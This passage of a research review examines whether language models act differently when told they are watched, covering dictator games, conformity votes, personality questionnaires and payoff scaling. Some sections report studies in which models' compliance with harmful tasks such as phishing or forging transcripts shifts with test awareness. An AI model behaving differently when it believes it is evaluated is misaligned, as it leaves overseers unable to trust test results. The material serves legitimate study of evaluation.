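*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues, without testing it experimentally, that telling somebody that nobody is observing them is not neutral and differs from a prompt that never mentions an observer.

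Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat the denial as an advantage. The monitored and unmonitored notices share words such as "observed" and "researchers", so a difference in results between them would suggest that the model responds to what the notice means and not just to keywords. This reasoning is sound, but the difference wasn't significant. Every session also mentioned observation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the denial.

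Suppose a model in a dictator game gives $30 when the prompt doesn't mention observers, $40 when told that nobody is watching and $42 when told that researchers are. Comparing only the last two prompts gives an observation effect of $2 and misses that mentioning observers at all raises giving by at least $10. If the gifts were instead $40, $30 and $40, the same comparison would give an effect of $10, even though being watched added nothing to the plain game. The model gave less only when the prompt promised privacy, perhaps because the promise read like permission to be selfish.

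Two statements that both seem to rule out a test can also have very different effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to print a marker when it is under evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency to nearly zero, but telling it that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, reduced it much less. The paper suggests this is because a model in ordinary use can still be under evaluation.

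The remedy is to compare three prompts, one that says the model is being watched, one that says it isn't, and one that doesn't mention observation. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) comes close to this in conversations between AI models. Its baseline prompt says only that the model is an AI talking to another AI, while other prompts say it is watched or unwatched. But the watched prompt also says the model will be permanently deleted if it breaks safety guidelines, which gives it a strategic reason to follow them.

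No published dictator game seems to include all three prompts. Mei and colleagues did not include a denial, and Polachek and colleagues included only a promise of confidentiality.

### Named votes and performance reviews

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote in a meeting of 20 people on questions with no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in the room. They gave the model a "private preference", say for the apple, then told it that several other members, four in the main comparison, preferred the banana. They counted a vote for the banana as conformity.

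The two versions of the prompt differed in only one sentence, which said whether the ballot was secret or named, with each vote visible to the whole group. Both versions gave the same opinions from the other members. If the model treated those opinions only as good advice about fruit, it should have followed them equally often in both versions.

Further tests always used a named ballot. One sentence stated whether the vote would count in the model's performance review. Another stated whether the model would keep working with the same people or never work with them again. The table shows how conformity changed in each comparison.

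| Model | Named instead of secret | Review instead of no review | Future work together instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| GPT-4o mini | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Gemini 2.5 | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no change | Rose substantially | Rose |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Rose to 100% | Rose | No clear rise |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No rise | No rise | No rise |

GPT-5.1 hardly responded when the group could see its vote, but it did respond when the vote had consequences. This looks more like a calculation about reputation than concern about image. For the models that responded to the named ballot, both explanations remain possible, because people who can see a vote can also hold it against the voter later.

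The review sentence doesn't specify who writes the review or why a manager would care about fruit, though, so the model has to infer a lot. A model that conforms is apparently treating the sentence as a hint that agreement is the better answer, which is also how a demand effect would work. The phrase "private preference" may be another hint, since it suggests that a public vote could differ.

The Llama 3.1 70B results also suggest that denying a review may itself change behavior. The model conformed in 100% of named votes when the prompt didn't mention a review, yet Bito and colleagues include it among the models that conformed more with a review than without one. If the same number of members disagreed with it in both tests, the sentence ruling out a review must have lowered its conformity below 100%. The comparison would then have measured the effect of the denial rather than the review.

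Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times for each number of disagreeing members. The repetitions add little because three of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 and the two Llama models at 0.1. The researchers swapped the two options to check for a bias towards one fruit, but testing the same sentences on dozens of different questions would have been more informative.

The design would transfer easily to a dictator game, with one sentence on whether the other participants can see the gift and who made it, and another on whether the gift counts in a review. If giving rose only with the review, that would favour strategic reputation as the explanation. The prompt would have to specify what the reviewer values, because an employer might reward keeping the money. Nobody seems to have published such a game, though the public notice in Jung and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma combines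 similar elements in a single prompt.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Every method so far adds words to the prompt, which can act as a norm cue or a hint about what the experimenter wants. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) avoid this in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* by changing the model's internal processing while keeping the prompt the same. They later retitled the paper *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, after the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

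The study was about test awareness, which here means only that a model states, or internally represents, that somebody is testing it. The experiment began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as drafting a phishing email. The requests in each pair were identical except that one named a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously made-up one, for example with "mock" in its address. Three reasoning models answered them: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Distill-Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

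Another language model then read the written reasoning and marked passages about whether the user was testing the first model, and passages only about the task.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the activations over each marked passage and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of passage apart. If h is the average for a passage, the probe calculates

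P(aware) = exp(m₊ · h) / (exp(m₊ · h) + exp(m₋ · h)).

The probe learned two lists of weights, m₊ for awareness and m₋ for its absence. The product m₊ · h is large when the activations h resemble those of passages about testing. The probe classified 93% to 95% of new passages correctly.

The last step used m₊ to edit the model. Abdelnabi and Salem found the 800 rows of the model's own weights that were most similar to m₊ and changed each row w to

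w + α · m₊.

A positive α makes the model more likely to reason about tests, and a negative α less likely. On new requests of the same kind, QwQ showed signs of test awareness in 18% of its answers before the edit, 58% with a positive α and 1% with a negative α. The other two models moved in the same directions.

Each model was asked to carry out 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, with a document tool to see whether its behaviour changed too. Each task had one version with a real name and one with a made-up name. The table shows how often the models complied.

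| Model | Version of task | Lower awareness | Unedited | Higher awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Made-up | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Made-up | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Made-up | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when the edit raised test awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that these models may have been trying to please the examiner, or may have reasoned that a test has no real consequences. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the edit lowered awareness, as if the possibility of a test had been restraining it. But it also complied slightly more when the edit raised awareness, so the effect did not simply grow with awareness.

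The size of the edits may explain part of this. The downward edits could be up to five times as strong as the upward ones, and a stronger edit is more likely to disrupt other things the model has learned, including when to refuse. The main results don't include random edits of the same size, which would have shown how much of the change comes from disruption alone. On two other sets of harmful requests, where a language model judged the answers, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance.

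### What else an intervention disturbs

Keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights instead rules out prompt differences as the cause of a change in behaviour. But the weights that help a model represent a test may also have other functions, so changing them can alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to that representation.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in individual neurons in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. A neuron is a single number inside a layer that sets how strongly a fixed pattern is added to the model's internal state. Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where a model said it might be facing a test and the rest of its reasoning, then held those neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning.

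Fixing 5,000 neurons this way cut the rate of statements about being tested from between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused harmful requests less often. Fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect on how often the models made statements about being tested.

QwQ may refuse less for some reason other than no longer suspecting a test. Feng and colleagues looked at questions where QwQ never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when they fixed 30,000 neurons, compared with 54.5% when they fixed random neurons, so removing statements about tests couldn't have caused this drop.

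Some of the patterns that these neurons add to the internal state promote refusal directly. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the intervention that cancelled the shift in the direction associated with refusal and kept the rest of the change. Statements about tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back.

The loss of statements about tests accounts for an estimated 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, a range compatible with no effect. The intervention's direct effect on refusal accounts for 48% to 57%. Unstated test awareness could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which may also include other internal changes. When the intervention targeted only 1,000 neurons, statements about tests fell while refusals barely changed, so smaller interventions may have fewer side effects.

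Their results also seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Both studies used QwQ-32B, but it complied less often with harmful tasks when Abdelnabi and Salem lowered its test awareness, and refused less often when Feng and colleagues did. The requests and scoring differed, so this isn't a strict contradiction, but it suggests that the effect of lowering test awareness depends heavily on how it is lowered.

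Evaluation awareness also overlaps with sycophancy, a tendency to please. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), strengthening GPT-OSS-20b's internal features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those related to scheming. Steering a model towards a trait that seems unrelated to safety can also make it less safe. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), pushing a model towards shorter answers made it more vulnerable to harmful requests.

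### Internal changes in money games

Researchers have already changed a model's internal state during economic games, but to study altruism rather than the effect of being watched. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* compares activity inside Llama 3.1 8B under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts described earlier. The researchers turned the difference into a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the model's internal state under a neutral prompt.

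The vector came from the dictator game but also changed how much Llama sent in the trust game. As investor, Llama sent an average of 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% with the vector applied in the generous direction and 2.8% with it applied in the selfish direction. The vector hardly changed the numerical answers to three short reasoning puzzles, so it doesn't just make the model print bigger numbers.

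*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a similar method and shows the problems with steering too strongly. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. At the strongest settings, however, the model sometimes gave reasoning that didn't match its choice, and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Steering strongly away from altruism raised offers instead of lowering them. A change in giving under such conditions is weak evidence about the concept the researcher meant to change.

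No one appears to have steered test awareness, or a representation of being watched, in a money game. A researcher could give a model the same dictator game prompt each time, with no mention of an observer, and measure whether its gifts change as the internal signal is raised or lowered. Because the prompt would stay the same, its wording couldn't explain a difference.

However, if the researcher built the vector by comparing dictator-game prompts with and without a witness, it might still capture the fairness associations of the word "witness" along with the idea of being watched. Building it from tasks unrelated to sharing, such as proofreading or arithmetic, would reduce this risk.

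Test awareness also differs from awareness of being watched. A model can treat a prompt as a test without representing an audience for its gift, and a public donation need not be part of a test. If raising test awareness increased giving, a demand effect would explain the result at least as well as image concern. A vector for being watched would be closer to the question, provided the researcher also measured its overlap with the altruism vector. If cancelling the overlap removed the increase in giving, the original intervention had probably been pushing the model towards generosity directly.

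## Socially desirable answers and actual choices

Few studies test whether models give more money when watched, but many test whether they describe themselves in flattering ways. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. A model with this bias might also give more in a dictator game when its prompt mentions an observer.

However, a person gives up nothing by ticking "very accurate" beside "I am generous" on a questionnaire, while a player who gives away $5 of $10 in a dictator game has $5 less. Even a weak wish to look good can therefore decide the questionnaire answer, but in the game it has to outweigh the wish to keep the money.

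### Measuring the bias in people

Psychologists usually can't check whether people are as good as they say they are, so they can ask about admirable but rare behaviour instead. The Marlowe–Crowne scale, published in 1960, includes the statement "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". This is true of hardly anyone, so a person who agrees with many such statements is probably describing themselves too favourably.

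Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 16 of the scale's 33 statements to 20 models, leaving out those about emotions and real-world interactions. They told each model either that its answer was confidential or that it would be made public and could be linked to the model. This is one of the few questionnaire experiments with a real observation cue. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean the model gave more socially desirable answers when told they would be public, GPT-4o averaged only 0.09.

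The small difference doesn't show that GPT-4o's private answers were candid, because the model may have given socially desirable answers in both conditions. Some of the statements may also be true of a chatbot. For example, a model that apologises whenever a user corrects it can reasonably agree that it always admits its mistakes.

### Recognising a personality test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how easily a model could tell that it was taking a personality test, but never mentioned an audience. Newer versions have since replaced all the models they used, so the numbers describe only older models, but later studies still build on the work.

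The models rated each of the questionnaire's 100 statements about the "Big Five" personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. People generally prefer to score high on four of these traits and low on the fifth, neuroticism, which includes worrying and coping badly with stress. Salecha and colleagues put between 1 and 20 statements in each prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. A prompt with 20 statements is much easier to recognize as a personality test than a prompt with one.

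The table shows GPT-4's average scores. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation among people, which measures how much people differ.

| Trait | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
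| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift that large would take a person from the middle of the population to above roughly 88% of it. A different comparison, of one statement with ten, gave shifts of 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

Salecha and colleagues also asked the models where the statements came from. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5, whose scores had also moved less. When GPT-4 was told it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers to single statements shifted about as much as they did when it was given five statements without being told. This is good evidence that recognising the test matters, although the researchers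 didn't measure test awareness inside the models.

Paraphrasing the statements left the effect about the same size, so it doesn't depend on memorised wording. Randomising the order of the questions also made little difference, which rules out a particular sequence as the cause.

The third check was reverse-coding, or rewording statements so that agreeing lowers the trait score, such as "I don't enjoy parties" for extraversion. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction in longer lists, whereas just agreeing more with every statement would have moved most of them in the undesirable direction. The shift was 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when agreeing always raised the trait score. If the effects of agreement and desirability add up, desirability alone accounts for the average of the two shifts, about 0.85.

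None of these checks shows that GPT-4 was trying to impress anyone. Its answers to single statements averaged close to 3, the middle of the scale, for extraversion and neuroticism. It may have answered neutrally because statements about things like going to parties don't apply to a chatbot, then answered as a pleasant fictional person once the prompt clearly called for a personality. Telling the model who would read its answers, and varying that reader, would help separate this explanation from concern about its image.

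### Newer models

More recent models still describe themselves favourably, though not on every trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which uses a different Big Five questionnaire, GPT-5 scores higher than people on average for agreeableness (4.27 vs 3.66) and lower for neuroticism (2.11 vs 3.04). Its extraversion score is slightly below the human one (3.10 vs 3.18). These scores come from a single condition, so they can't show whether GPT-5 would answer differently if it didn't recognise the test.

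Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, compared two conditions, using a method that psychologists also use with people. Nine models played 50 invented characters with known personalities. They filled in the questionnaire once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the effect on each trait as

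d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes.

If the characters' scores rise by 0.5 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 2. The earlier study measured changes in human standard deviations, which are a different unit, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression had consistently large effects. This shows that the models can identify and give answers that look good on request, but not that they do so without being asked.

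Okada and colleagues then made it harder to choose answers for their social desirability. They paired statements about different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equally desirable, and asked which was more accurate. A model might have to choose between being organised and being sociable. This made the effect much smaller, and the answers still largely matched the characters' intended personalities.

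In a dictator game, people rate an even split as far more appropriate than keeping everything. A model that tends to give socially approved answers can easily identify the approved choice, even if the prompt doesn't mention an observer.

### Hiding the purpose of a question

Language models can give less flattering answers when asked indirectly. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a study in which models avoided endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly but expressed them when prompted indirectly.

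Sociologists often use factorial surveys for this purpose. Respondents judge descriptions of people in which several details vary at once, so they can't easily tell which detail the researchers care about. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four of these surveys on eleven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and on about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents played a landlord and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing, from 1 to 5.

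People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. Across the surveys, instruction-tuned models often favoured groups that people rated less favourably. Yet the same models showed stereotypes in other tasks, such as writing more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans when continuing passages from Wikipedia.

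Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers that the models learned during training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the models or examining them internally. Some of their results also fit this explanation poorly. The base version of Mistral already rated trans women 0.17 points higher than men. The instruction-tuned Llama 70B showed almost no stereotyping about gender identity in a separate question-answering test, so there is no clear evidence of bias behind its favourable rating.

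If the explanation is right, disguises that work on people may fail on models. A researcher could present a dictator game as a story about a landlord, but a phrase like "a fair share" might still cue a norm and prompt the socially approved answer.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to remove social desirability bias from simulated surveys. Models received the profiles of 5,441 invented Americans and answered questions from a national election survey as those people. For most questions, the researchers labelled one answer or one end of the scale as socially desirable. They measured how much more the simulated answers leaned that way than real respondents' answers. If 80% of simulated respondents and 60% of real ones choose the desirable answer, the gap is +0.20. The average gap was +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.12 for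 Llama 3.1 70B and +0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The most effective remedy was to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. This reduced the average absolute gap from 0.31 to 0.25 for Llama 8B and from 0.20 to about 0.16 for GPT-4.1 mini, but it didn't help Llama 70B. The third-person wording may make the task seem less like an evaluation of the model, reduce the pressure to agree with the user, or turn role-play into prediction. Chapala and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these explanations.

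Another preamble promised that answers "will not be evaluated or judged". With it, GPT-4.1 mini's average gap grew by 0.065. The gap also grew, by 0.042, with a preamble that praised logic and objectivity and didn't mention being judged. The promise may therefore have had little to do with the increase, though denying the evaluation may have drawn attention to it.

The desirable answer was always the more left-leaning one, so the gaps may partly reflect political bias. A question about drug addiction is a cleaner test because left- and right-wing respondents answered it similarly. GPT-4.1 mini's gap on that question was +0.30 and fell by 0.06 with the third-person wording. But its gap was slightly negative on gender roles, where left- and right-wing respondents also differed little.

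### Self-ratings and forced choices

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared self-descriptions with choices in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. The average, 5.65, becomes 77.5% when the scale is converted to run from 0% to 100%:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775.

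The models also chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend should keep $100 or donate all of it, and whether someone should wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger. They picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference of about 12 percentage points between the models' self-rated altruism and their choices a "virtue signaling gap" and concludes that models overestimate their own altruism.

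But the 65.6% is a share of choices, while the 77.5% is a position on an agreement scale. One statement is that the model usually encourages users to do small favours that help someone else a lot. A model that does this 70% of the time could honestly give the statement the highest rating, which counts as 100%. The share of altruistic choices also depends on how demanding the scenarios are. Replacing the drowning stranger with somebody who needs directions would probably raise the share without any change in the models.

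A model that agreed with everything would also rate itself highly. Only three of the 15 statements are reverse-coded, so a model that gave every statement a 7 would score 80%. Andric mentions a tendency to agree as one possible reason for the gap.

Comparing models with one another avoids some of the problems with the two scales. Models with higher self-ratings tended to choose altruistically more often, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.36, p = 0.08). With only 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

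Andric also tested associations by asking models to sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest". The score is

P(positive word sorted as other-interest) + P(negative word sorted as self-interest) − 1.

A model that sorts every word as expected scores 1, and the average was 0.87. These scores did not significantly predict altruistic choices (r = 0.22, p = 0.29). However, they mostly measure whether a model knows what the words mean, and so many models scored near 1 that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

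The models had nothing at stake in the forced choices, even within the story, because the prompts said the model was advising a friend, who would be the one to lose the $100 or swim out to the stranger. Andric acknowledges that this measures recommendations to others. A model's advice can differ greatly from its choices as a player, as it did for Mistral Small 3.1 in the dictator games run by Cook and colleagues.

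Four scenarios resemble a dictator game, with choices such as keeping $10 or splitting it evenly in secret. But Andric combines them with the other scenarios in one score and includes no public version for comparison. In a pilot study that included a balanced option, every model chose that option every time. Removing it revealed differences between models, but a real dictator game allows an even split.

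### From self-description to a gift

Social desirability bias makes it more plausible that a model splits the money evenly in a dictator game only because it has learned that people approve of that answer. The model may also give up no more by printing "50" than by rating itself flatteringly, although in the game it is told that the gift reduces its own payoff.

A model with a social desirability bias won't necessarily give more when told it is being watched. In the personality study, scores shifted once the models could recognise the test. A dictator game, with its two players and round sum of money, may be just as recognisable, so even a strongly biased model could give the same amount whether or not it is told it is being watched.

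A model's flattering self-description also does not reliably indicate how much it will give. In Andric's study, Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was 75% and Phi 4's was 82%. When Cook and colleagues had the same two models play the dictator game, Maverick gave about 2% and Phi 4 gave about half.

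## Payoffs that nobody receives

A person who gives away $4 of $10 in a laboratory goes home with $6. Economists call such an experiment incentivised because the choice determines a reward the participant wants. The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this, called induced value, in 1976. If an experimenter promises to pay a buyer $5 for a token, the token is worth $5 to that buyer, whatever they think of tokens. This works only if participants want more money, know how their choices affect their pay, and care more about the pay than about other things, such as avoiding boredom.

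Experiments on language models usually copy the instructions from human experiments but leave out the payment. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the dictator prompt describes the rest of the $100 as "the amount you keep for yourself", but no money is paid. Wang and colleagues list induced value, the use of rewards to give participants known incentives, among the principles of human experiments. Of the twelve published model studies they reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment scheme in the prompt, six didn't, and two did so for only some tasks.

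*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* repeats an experiment in which people received $2.50 and could turn their points into tickets for a $30 lottery. The models read the same lottery instructions, but the paper acknowledges, more openly than most, that the lottery had no consequence for them.

The models understood the rules and answered every comprehension question correctly. The three reasoning models also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns a player more points whatever the other player does. Stated points can therefore guide a model's choices, but that doesn't mean the model wants the points.

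### A free choice and a costly one

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models share points differently when told they can keep some themselves. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In the no-stake task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The prompt said, "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." The stake task was the same except that the agent could keep points.

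Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to its own group minus the points it gives to the other group. The label effect is how much higher favouritism is when the prompt shows the group names than when it hides them, measured before the agent has seen anyone play. For gpt-4.1-mini, this effect was 6.23 points in the costless task and 1.84 in the stake task. It was also smaller in the stake task for the other eleven OpenAI models whose label effect in the costless task was above 3 points.

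Chen concludes that the large label effect is mostly an artefact of choices that cost the agent nothing. That may be right, but the effect fell from 6.23 to 1.84 partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to hand out unequally. Suppose gpt-4.1-mini kept four points and gave away six. A label effect of 1.84 would then mean about 3.9 points for its own group and 2.1 for the other, so its own group would get 65% of what it gave away. In the costless task, its own group got about 81%. The share would still have dropped, but by less than the fall in the label effect suggests.

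For GPT-5.6 Terra, the label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25. A model that kept 7.75 points and gave the other 2.25 to its own group would also have a label effect of 2.25, even though everything it gave away went to its own group. This is possible, since most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average. Comparing each group's share of the points given away would avoid the problem.

Chen also changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time, apparently with gpt-4.1-mini, and ran each version 72 times. With the original wording, the agent gave all ten points to one player in 54% to 58% of answers. Deleting "you receive nothing either way" reduced this to 25%. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero, and the agent kept about four points.

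Chen's explanation is that the model acts out its group membership when it gives up nothing by choosing. The prompt describes two players who differ only in their group and asks the model to divide points between them. With nothing to give up and no history between the players, the group name is the only information that could justify an unequal split. The sentence about receiving nothing also rules out self-interest. When the model can keep points, it has its own payoff to consider as well. Mentioning a witness in an otherwise bare dictator game could prompt a similar performance.

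However, deleting the sentence more than halved the all-or-nothing answers, even though the agent still had no way to keep points and so gave up nothing by giving them away. The option to keep points also gave the agent a third place to put them. A version that let the agent throw points away would help show how much of the change comes from having to give up points it could have kept.

### Copying what others gave

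Before the stake task, some agents saw a log of ten earlier rounds. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average without the log and between 0 and 2.8 with it. The only exceptions were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-6 Astra. Giving up a point meant the same loss in both cases, so the agents seem to have used the log as a guide to how much to give.

The models could also become much stingier. In another test, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along with it. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, even when the possible recipients had not taken part.

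Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones to test whether agents copy what they see. The table shows favouritism in the stake task, where a positive number means the agent favoured its own group. The last two columns split the first script into the agent's own past choices and everybody else's.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Only own choices shown | Only others' choices shown |
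|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 5.07 | 4.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | 0.23 | 4.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | 1.61 | 3.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −0.28 | 0.65 |

In the third script, all of the models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. This script is the most informative, because models that had a fixed loyalty to their own group, or were reciting what psychology textbooks say about groups, should still have favoured their own.

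These results make copying a more plausible explanation for the higher contributions in public goods games with individual feedback.

### Even splits in the newest models

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, all released in 2026, hardly favoured either group when they played real rounds instead of reading scripts. Chen describes all three as splitting the points 5/5 throughout, in both the costless task and the stake task. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies.

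These splits are between two other players, so they don't show that the models would divide $10 evenly between themselves and a recipient. In the stake task, a literal 5/5 split means the model keeps nothing, which is more generous than the usual even split in a dictator game. But a favouritism score near zero doesn't by itself show that the model kept nothing, because an agent that kept eight points and gave one to each player would also score zero.

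Astra's even splits aren't a fixed rule, since it favours its own group after reading scripted logs in which other groups do so. Chen argues that Astra splits evenly in real rounds because every copy starts that way, so each one sees only even splits and continues them. Opus 5.5 copies generosity towards the other group but shows little favouritism towards its own, even when everyone else does.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Rewriting it in plain prose removed the effect of the log on gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism, but the effect persisted through every rewording in the nine stronger OpenAI models. If a model's sharing depends this much on examples, an observation experiment that includes earlier rounds needs to show the same rounds in its public and private versions.

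### The same game with different numbers

If a model treated stated payoffs as rewards, its choices should depend on how the payoffs compare with one another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties. Each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's penalty is 0 and the cooperator's is 10.

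The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory, a player who cares only about the penalties has utility

U = −λ × penalty.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number λ preserves the order of the utilities and the ratios between their differences, so the player should make the same choices at every λ. But all five models changed how often they cooperated as λ varied.

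| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 points |

Chance alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the λ labels among the games 2,000 times, and gaps as large as the observed ones were very rare.

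Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size. A player that places a fixed value on looking cooperative should do the opposite, cooperating more when the penalties are small. Suppose looking cooperative is worth as much to the player as avoiding 3 penalty points. When λ is 1, defecting against a cooperator saves 2 points, so the player cooperates. When λ is 10, defecting saves 20 points, so the player defects.

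People don't follow the theory perfectly either, since stakes affect their choices too. But Han and colleagues note that these effects are generally modest and tend to go in the same direction within a game. They are clearest when the stakes are large compared with people's income. The models' choices shifted in different directions, and shifted most when the numbers were small. A person has good reason to treat $1 and $1,000 differently because $1,000 buys more, but the larger number has no further consequence for a model.

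Han and colleagues suggest possible causes including how models process fractions, differences in training, and a distorted version of human stake effects learned from text. Their design can't separate these causes. Fractions may explain much of the effect, since Chen found that gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism per ten points stayed about the same between 4 and 100 coins. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away half of 200 rupees and only a fifth of 2,000, so the size of the stake can matter even when the amounts are whole numbers.

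Small numbers also changed the effect of assigning a personality. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". The game's story is a criminal interrogation, so a model might take a cooperative suspect to be one who helps the police, though that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern at larger scales.

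### Can a stated cost reveal a preference?

One answer is that no reward is necessary. Economists who study revealed preference ask whether a single ranking of outcomes can describe a person's choices, and make no claim about what the person feels. Wang and colleagues tested models this way. They had each model divide 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, and changed the exchange rates each time, so a point might be worth more to one player than to the other.

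On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a player's choices never contradict one another, GPT-4o scored 0.994 on average and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.999. Averages for people in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. A formula for generosity can therefore describe these models' choices at least as well as it describes most people's. But a high score doesn't show that a model wants anything, because a program that always gave away half the points would also score 1.

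The model may instead be playing a role. The prompt describes a player with money to lose, and the model writes what such a player would do. The cost is then part of the story, like the host or the witness. A model could give $30 because that suits the character, and it might give $50 when playing a different character, even if the stated cost were the same.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides evidence for both answers. The researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking of the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing.

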